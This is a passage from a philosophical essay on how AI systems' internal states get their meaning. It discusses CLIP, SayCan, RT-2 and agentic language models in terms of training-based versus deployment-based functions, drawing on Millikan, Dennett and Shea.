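They are perhaps too hard on CLIP. When someone photographs a dog and captions the photograph, the dog is a common cause of the picture and the caption. Their own argument from pre-training says that a model may predict best by tracking the causes of its data, and it is hard to see why that would apply to sentences but not to captioned photographs. Still, if enough people had captioned pictures of wolves "dog", training would have rewarded CLIP for matching wolves with "dog". So the problem of separating the facts from what people say about them affects CLIP too.

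SayCan, from 2022, joins a language model to a robot. If someone asks for help with a spill, the language model breaks the request into simple actions that the robot can already perform, such as finding a sponge and picking it up. But SayCan's developers didn't train the language model on how the actions turned out, so the robot's successes and failures don't change the model's parameters. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the robot therefore adds nothing to what the language model's states represent.

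RT-2, from 2023, began as a model that processed images and text, and its developers then trained it to turn camera images and a person's requests into movements. More recent systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, learn from images, language, records of movements and information about the position of the robot's body. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some states in these systems persist because they help the system choose actions that bring about a particular result.

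An internal state that helps a robot arm grasp a cup would resemble the frog's detector, because it might represent either the cup's position or the pattern the cup makes in the camera image. A photograph of a cup could produce the same pattern, but the arm would have no cup to grasp. The pattern explains successful grasps only because a cup usually produces it, which is a reason to think the state represents the cup's position.

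This reasoning works best if the robot tried various movements and training kept those that lifted the cup. If the robot learned to copy recorded movements instead, it succeeded by matching the recording. Cups then explain its success less directly, through their effect on the recorded movements, much as Paris affects what people write about Paris. Training on cups also gives no new function to states that play no part in handling objects.

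### Whether functions come from training or from purposes

The arguments so far mostly assume that a model's functions come from its training. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects this assumption. (Etiological functions depend on an item's causal history, and metasemantics studies how things get their meaning.) It proposes instead that AI systems have "deployment functions". A system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A part of the system then has the function of doing whatever it does that contributes to the system's purpose.

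Nobody designed the states inside a neural network individually, and engineers often don't know what they do. Hurshman argued in 2024 that these states therefore can't get functions from people's intentions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would last, and the minerals contributed to that by forming plates. In the same way, a state in a chatbot may contribute to correct answers by tracking capital cities, whether or not the developers know the state exists.

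This proposal would change several verdicts. If people use a purely pre-trained model to answer factual questions, its states can have functions that concern the facts, even though its training rewarded only prediction. SayCan's language model can have functions that concern sponges, because people use it to fetch sponges. Even a chance duplicate of a trained model would have content as soon as someone used it. The rater example also becomes easier, since most users want true answers and don't care what a rater would believe.

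Deployment functions suit researchers who look inside models, because they usually want to know how a state affects the model's performance now rather than how it arose. But deployment functions make content depend on what people currently want. If one person uses a model to check facts and another uses the same copy to find out what most people believe, the same state would be about a city for the first and about public opinion for the second. Dennett could accept this, as he did for the coin tester in Panama. Anyone who wants to know whether a model has content of its own will think that deployment functions provide only the kind of content people lend to their tools.

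Millikan's theory already leaves some room for people's purposes, since a key gets its derived function from the locksmith's intention. Similarly, developers who employ raters because they want true answers may give the model the function of answering truly, even if the rewards favour common opinion in 20 cases out of 1,000. In those cases, training would have produced something defective, like a badly cut key. This is more plausible for the model's answers than for its inner states, because the developers may have no intentions about those states. Extending the function to them would require something like the argument about Roman concrete.

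### Which part of an agent has the content

Many AI systems now combine one or more language models with a memory, search tools and programs that carry out actions. It is unclear what in such a system has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention several possibilities, including the language model, a planning component, and the temporary state of the whole system.

A language model acting as a travel agent might read an airline's website, write "departs 9.40" in a file of notes, and an hour later read the note and order a taxi. On Millikan's theory, the note has a producer and a consumer. If the developers trained the model to write notes and act on them, the note can represent the flight's departure time, and it is wrong if the flight leaves at 9.20. This doesn't require anything in the model's parameters to represent that flight. If the developers instead added the file to a model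 that was already trained, no training has fitted the writing and the reading to each other. The note's content would then have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the meaning of the English words or from the developers' purposes.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* follows Shea in holding that to find out what a state represents, one has to examine how later parts of the system use it. Researchers have hardly begun to do this for agents. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), all the evidence about inner representations comes from models studied without the tools and memory around them. Some of these models have states that encode beliefs but don't guide their actions, and the paper suggests that structured prompts and added components may work by connecting such states to behaviour. If so, a new component could give an unused state its first consumer. On a historical theory,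 the state would acquire a function only after training or the system's builders had kept the connection because it worked.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also think the contents of AI systems may not match human concepts. Training favours whatever helps with prediction, reward or control, and this may not line up with the categories people have words for. Testing rival contents requires a list of candidates, and a list that contains only the city, the word and the raters' beliefs may leave out what the state represents.
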